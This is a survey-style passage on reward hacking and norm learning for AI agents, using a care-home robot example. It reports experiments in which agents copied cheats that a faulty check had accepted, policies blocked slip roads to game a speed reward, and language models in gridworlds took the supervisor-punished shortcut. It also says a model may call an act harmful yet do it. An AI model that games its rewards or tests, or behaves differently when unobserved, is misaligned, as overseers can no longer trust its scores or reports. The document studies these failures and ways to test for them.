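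Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours without labels. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when these networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

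Vaid compares this with research on *descriptive norms*, which are beliefs about what others actually do. People follow a rule less when they see others break it and get approval. The agents may also have copied the cheat because it was the only working solution they could see, which would explain why so many copied cheats that had been rejected. This could also explain why agents seem to follow their peers here but ignore them in NormGym, where obeying a norm often means not making a move, which leaves other agents nothing to copy.

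### Telling a norm from a common vice

A robot that treated every common behaviour as a norm would also learn bad behaviour. If most of the care staff talk over residents who are slow to speak, the robot should not conclude that it ought to do the same. Sanctions help the robot tell norms from habits, because people tend to object when someone breaks a norm. Nobody would object if one member of staff waited for an answer, so by this test interrupting is a habit.

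But this test would have failed in Vaid's teams. The record labelled honest code as rejected and cheats as accepted because the labels came from a faulty automatic check. An agent that learned only from those labels would have concluded that the group required cheating, although the people who set the task had forbidden it in writing. An agent therefore has to consider who or what issued a sanction, and whether that person or program has any authority to change the rule.

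Genuine norms can also be harmful. Suppose the staff frown at any colleague who spends too long helping one resident to eat. Either of the learning methods above would teach the robot to follow this norm and hurry, and the residents harmed by the norm may be the least able to show their disapproval. As a precaution, the robot could follow a harmless custom about a chair without asking for a reason, but check with somebody responsible before following a norm that leaves a resident hungry. To do this, it would need an estimate of the residents' welfare as well as a record of sanctions.

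Objections also work better if they come early. In Vaid's experiments, a teammate's warning in the group chat held cheating to 20% when the record had no labels. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning.

### Avoiding sanctions and accepting the norm

An agent can obey a norm only because it expects punishment, or because it counts breaking the norm as bad in itself. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* treats this as a matter of degree, which can be measured by how far a person's obedience depends on outside rewards. The two motives lead to the same behaviour in NormGym, where a red cross follows every violation, but an agent that obeys only to avoid punishment has no reason to obey when nobody is looking.

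Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step and would save two steps by parking in the absent resident's chair. If it loses 20 points for each sanction, it keeps off the chair whenever the chance of a sanction is above 10%. At night the chance may be 1%, which makes the expected loss 0.2 points, so the robot parks there to save 2 points. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan instead subtract a penalty for the violation itself, multiplied by the agent's belief that the norm exists. If that penalty is 5 points and the robot is 95% sure of the norm, it would lose 4.75 points by parking there at any hour, so it keeps off the chair. They note that designers can often build this motivation into a machine, which they can't do with people.

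However, such a robot also obeys norms it has inferred wrongly, and about two thirds of the norms that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer believed in did not exist. It may also keep obeying a norm that has ended, so it has to keep learning. Once the absent resident returns and people use the chair again, each person who sits there would divide the robot's odds that the norm exists by 20, and it would soon stop avoiding the chair. An agent whose classifier stops learning partway through, like those of Vinitsky and colleagues, might go on objecting to anyone in the chair, including its owner.

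## Testing an objective before relying on it

A robot that learned to keep people off a resident's chair while the resident was away would pass any test that week, then fail by keeping the owner off it too when they came home. Every objective described so far carries a similar risk. A designer can check an objective only against behaviour she has seen or imagined, but training searches for whatever behaviour scores highest, which may be new to her.

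*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to keep human drivers moving. The designer wants short journeys but rewards average speed, which is correlated with short journeys in ordinary traffic. Cars trained on this reward learned to block the slip roads, which kept traffic on the main road flowing freely but left the drivers behind them waiting indefinitely. People rarely stop indefinitely on a slip road, so records of ordinary driving would not have revealed the flaw.

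### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every proxy is *hackable*, meaning that some change of policy would raise the proxy's score and lower the true reward. This can hold even when the agent can choose from only some policies. In environments with finitely many states and actions, and with rewards that depend only on the current state and action, it is enough for the available policies to include an *open set*. This means that, for at least one available policy, the agent could change its action probabilities slightly in any direction and the result would still be an available policy.

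The theorem still applies after bad policies are ruled out, because the remaining policies can still include an open set. This is true of the policies that come within a fixed margin of the best proxy score, and of those that choose one particular action at least 99% of the time in every state. Unless the proxy ranks such policies exactly as the true reward does, some policy changes that raise the proxy score will lower the true reward.

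When a robot can choose only from a short, fixed list of policies, its reward can omit something its owner values and still be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, which omits the kitchen, is unhackable. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth twice as much to the owner. Whether one omission is safe therefore depends on what else the reward omits.

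Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict. For example, it counts a policy that does badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward, even though training is unlikely to find such a policy. They advise using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it.

### How the true reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as a model is optimised more strongly against a proxy. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models on those labels to serve as proxies. They optimised GPT-3 models against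 the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. As optimisation increased, the true reward rose at first and later fell.

They fitted a formula to each method, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

Best of n: true reward = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β log d)

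The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, keeping the best of 8 responses would raise the true reward by 0.80. Keeping the best of 150 would raise it by 1.00, but keeping the best of 60,000 would raise it by only 0.66.

Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the results. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation, but its true reward peaked at nearly the same divergence. The usual drift penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might depend on their settings. Methods without a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement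 learning also fits these methods, and that correcting for response length did not solve the problem.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) explains why there is a single peak for methods that choose among several responses by their proxy scores. The *hacking threshold* is the setting, such as the number of responses, beyond which the true reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. The paper proves that for best of n and similar methods, the expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. Some proxies therefore never lead to hacking. If the true reward has risen and then started to fall, it will not recover, so the designer can stop increasing the setting.

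Finding the threshold requires a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy wrong about only the top 5% of 60,000 responses. They loosened the selection so that the response with the highest proxy score was not always chosen. With about 50 or more responses to choose from, this gave about 10% more true reward than always choosing the highest-scoring one. The models were small. The true scores were known by design or came from another reward model, but in a care home, residents would have to supply them.

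### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy by how well it tracks the true reward under a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. The correlation r between the two rewards must be above zero for the situations and actions that occur under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. They proved that

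true gain / σ ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain / σ̃ − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

where the gains are improvements over the base policy, and σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under it. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions departs from the old one. The proof assumes that the new policy does nothing the base policy never does. Training then maximises the proxy return minus λ√χ², with λ = σ̃√(1 − r²), so a weaker correlation calls for a stronger penalty.

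Suppose the care-home robot starts by copying a mixture of trips, and disturbing the residents has a true weight of −8.

| Trip | Share of trips at first | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the chairs, 10 steps | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| Behind the chairs with some wandering, 14 steps | 45% | 6 | 6 |
| In front of the television, 6 steps | 5% | 14 | 6 |

The correlation is 0.69, so the proxy looks sensible. A robot that maximises it crosses on every trip, and its average true reward falls from 8 to 6. With the penalty, the robot goes directly behind the chairs on about 80% of trips and crosses on the other 20%. This raises the average true reward to about 9.2, but the robot now crosses four times as often as it did at first. The theorem's guarantee covers the average true reward, which a robot can raise by wandering less while breaking a norm more often.

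Laidlaw and colleagues tried the method in four simulations and with a chatbot. The table gives the true reward in the simulations, where higher is better. The traffic and blood glucose rewards are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Blood glucose | Watering tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
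| With a KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| With a χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |

The glucose results show why it matters whether a penalty compares actions or situations. The proxy gave too much weight to the price of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy action by action, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Penalising unusual situations prevented this. The chi-squared penalty also rises much faster than the KL penalty when behaviour becomes very different from the base policy's.

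The figures overstate how well every penalty works, because the researchers tried several weights for each one and reported the weight that scored best on the true reward. A designer who doesn't know the true reward would have to estimate the correlation from a sample of people's judgements.

### A proof about catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider how badly a much more capable agent could do. They study objectives that reward outcomes, however the agent brings them about. By catastrophe they mean a result below a safety threshold, which is itself no higher than what an untrained agent would achieve. They prove that a highly capable agent can stay above the threshold only if its objective contains enough information about the true reward:

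information ≥ D / p

Here p is the best chance such an agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is larger when the threshold is further above the result of optimising an unrelated objective.

The bound is sometimes easy to meet. If the threshold is 0.5 and an unrelated objective would yield about 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. With p at one in a million, the objective then needs at least 2.3 million bits, or roughly 0.3 megabytes. But for a coding agent, an outcome is the whole future record of requests, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Their conclusion that specifying such an objective is impractical depends on these estimates as well as on the theorem.

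The theorem also makes strong assumptions. The designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment, and the agent then finds the best possible policy for that objective. The designer's preferences are independent of what the agent can achieve, and the true value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. An extended version lets similar outcomes share a value, but the value of one group of outcomes still gives no information about another group. This assumption is unrealistic in a care home, where a designer who learns that one resident minds a blocked view can infer a good deal about the other residents.

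Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, even a very small amount of information is enough for an agent trained on some proxy to do better than an untrained agent, as long as it does not optimise the proxy too hard. They also suggest updating the objective as people react to what the agent does, but their theorem does not cover this.

### Language models in the gridworlds

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the environments of *AI Safety Gridworlds* into text and had language models play them. Each environment designed to test the objective has an *observed reward*, which the agent receives, and a *hidden reward*, which measures what the designer wanted. When the observed reward is much higher than the hidden reward, the agent is scoring well without doing what the designer intended.

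In Absent Supervisor, a short path crosses a tile that brings a punishment only when a supervisor is present. The hidden reward counts the punishment either way. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 28.09 and a hidden reward of 13.39, each out of a maximum of about 40. All four models tested preferred the short path whether or not the supervisor was present, so the result does not show that they behaved worse when the supervisor was absent. Their prompts also left out the goal, the rewards and the safety rule.

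In Boat Race, an agent earns reward for moving onto arrow tiles in the right direction, and the designer wants it to complete laps. GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping back and forth between two cells. Çağatan and Zhao tested whether stating the goal would help another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, and compared that model with a version trained to reason at length.

| Model | Goal stated? | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
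|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | No | −19.94 | −9.06 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Yes | 6.82 | 21.96 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | No | 24.07 | 48.42 |

Stating the goal helped considerably, but the reasoning model did better without it. It also earned a high hidden reward in a test of whether agents accept being switched off, but it had mistaken the tile that could switch it off for an item to collect. A tester who looked only at the score would have concluded that it accepted shutdown.

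Çağatan and Zhao also trained four smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, the models scored badly on both the observed and hidden rewards, with no comparable gap between them. In Absent Supervisor, the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 observed and 25 hidden before the researchers had to stop the run. Two of three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 observed and 10 hidden. Training therefore improved the hidden score, which reflects what the designer wanted, but left it about 15 below the observed score. In Boat Race, both models reached about 22 observed and almost nothing hidden, because they never learned that they could complete a lap. Prompts that encouraged exploration in Absent Supervisor made the models take the shortcut later but didn't prevent it.

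All these models are well behind the frontier of December 2026, so their scores say little about how current systems would do.

### What reward models prefer

When a reward model supplies the objective, a designer can also test directly which texts it scores higher. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, asked whether reward models that do well on RewardBench, a standard benchmark of chat, reasoning and safety, also give higher scores to socially desirable text. They converted existing datasets into pairs of texts and recorded which text in each pair 27 reward models scored higher, looking most closely at five leading models.

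| Test | What each pair contains | Accuracy of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Gretel | A safe and an unsafe response | 84.0–92.2% |
| Moral Stories | An action that follows a social norm and one that breaks it | 88.0–95.1% |
| ETHICS | A better and a worse option under one of several ethical ideas | 70.3–75.1% |

Moral Stories comes closest to testing unwritten norms, because the prompt does not mention the norm. The high scores suggest that reward models have learned many widely shared norms, but they don't show that a model could learn a custom specific to one home, which NormGym tests in agents.

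Results on stereotypes were less even. Given a stereotypical sentence and its opposite, a model called Skywork-8B preferred the opposite 49% of the time, but this average combined biases in opposite directions. The model preferred the opposite in only 36% of pairs about gender and 42% of pairs about professions, compared with 57% for race and 60% for religion. Another model, ArmoRM-8B, showed almost no preference between male and female pronouns in one test, but had the strongest preference of the five models for gender stereotypes in another.

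Across the 24 models with published RewardBench scores, the benchmark ranking correlated with average accuracy on the three tests in the table at 0.80. The correlation with avoiding stereotypes was 0.56 for race and 0.52 for religion, but −0.37 for gender, which could be due to chance. Among the 13 models built only as reward models, the correlation with average accuracy was only 0.48, which could also be due to chance. A good RewardBench score is therefore some evidence of social judgement in general, but no evidence that a model avoids gender stereotypes.

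The wording of a test prompt can affect the result as much as the choice of model. On one set of everyday moral cases, the reward model INF-ORM-70B chose the acceptable action 39.4% of the time with the standard prompt and 99.6% of the time when the prompt included instructions on what to look for. Ghazaryan and Dönmez used only English data and did not train a chatbot on any of these reward models to see how it would behave.

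### Judging an act and doing it

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark from 2023, tests how an agent behaves while it pursues a goal. According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), the agent plays through a text-based story, chooses from a menu of actions, some of them unethical, and earns reward for achieving goals. Agents trained by reinforcement learning with no ethical safeguards achieved the most and behaved unethically most often. GPT-4, since replaced by much stronger models, showed a sharp trade-off between achieving goals and behaving ethically. The benchmark measures success and misconduct separately, which would be useful in a care home. A tester could count the robot's deliveries and, separately, the people it disturbed, though breaches of customs that protect nobody would need a third count.

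Good answers about conduct cannot replace such a test. In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini noted in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth, then carried on. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that a model may call an act harmful when asked and still do it. A care-home robot could correctly answer every question about blocking the television and still block it on the way to the kitchen.

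### Tests for the care-home robot

Suppose training has given the robot a penalty of 5 for crossing in front of viewers, and it now goes behind the chairs every time. Before relying on this penalty, the designer could change the conditions one at a time.

| Condition | What the designer sets up | What would count as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| New rooms | Rearranged chairs, a longer detour, a second television | The robot disturbs viewers because the layout has changed |
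| Changed customs | The absent resident returns, and residents start keeping a different chair free | The robot still avoids the old chair or parks in the new one |
| No observer | The same errands with no staff present, and at night, with a record of the robot's movements | The robot takes different routes or parks where it otherwise would not |
| People who cannot complain | Residents who are asleep, confined to bed or unable to speak | The robot treats their silence as permission |
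| Heavier optimisation | Copies of the robot saved at several stages of training, each judged by residents | The proxy score rises while the residents' judgements get worse |

Even a small change to the room can alter what the robot does. If somebody moves a bookcase and the detour takes 12 steps instead of 10, a penalty of 5 is no longer enough to stop the robot from crossing.

If residents cannot complain, someone who knows them has to judge the robot's behaviour, and the designer should report those residents' results separately. A robot that disturbs one trip in twenty looks good on average, but all the disturbed trips may involve the same resident.

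The test also needs enough trips. If the robot breaks no norm in 60 independent trips, its true violation rate could still be nearly 5%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 trips without a violation.

Software can help decide which trips people should review. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) tested a set of detectors on 2,156 training episodes that experts had labelled. The detectors found 81.7% of the reward hacking cases, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. But some of the detectors compare the proxy with a measured true objective, so in a care home they would still depend on people's judgements.

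If the designer adjusts the reward after every failure until the robot passes, the tests become part of the proxy, and the robot may pass them without behaving any better elsewhere. She therefore needs to reserve some rooms and judges for a final test after she has finished changing the reward, and to find new ones if the robot fails it.
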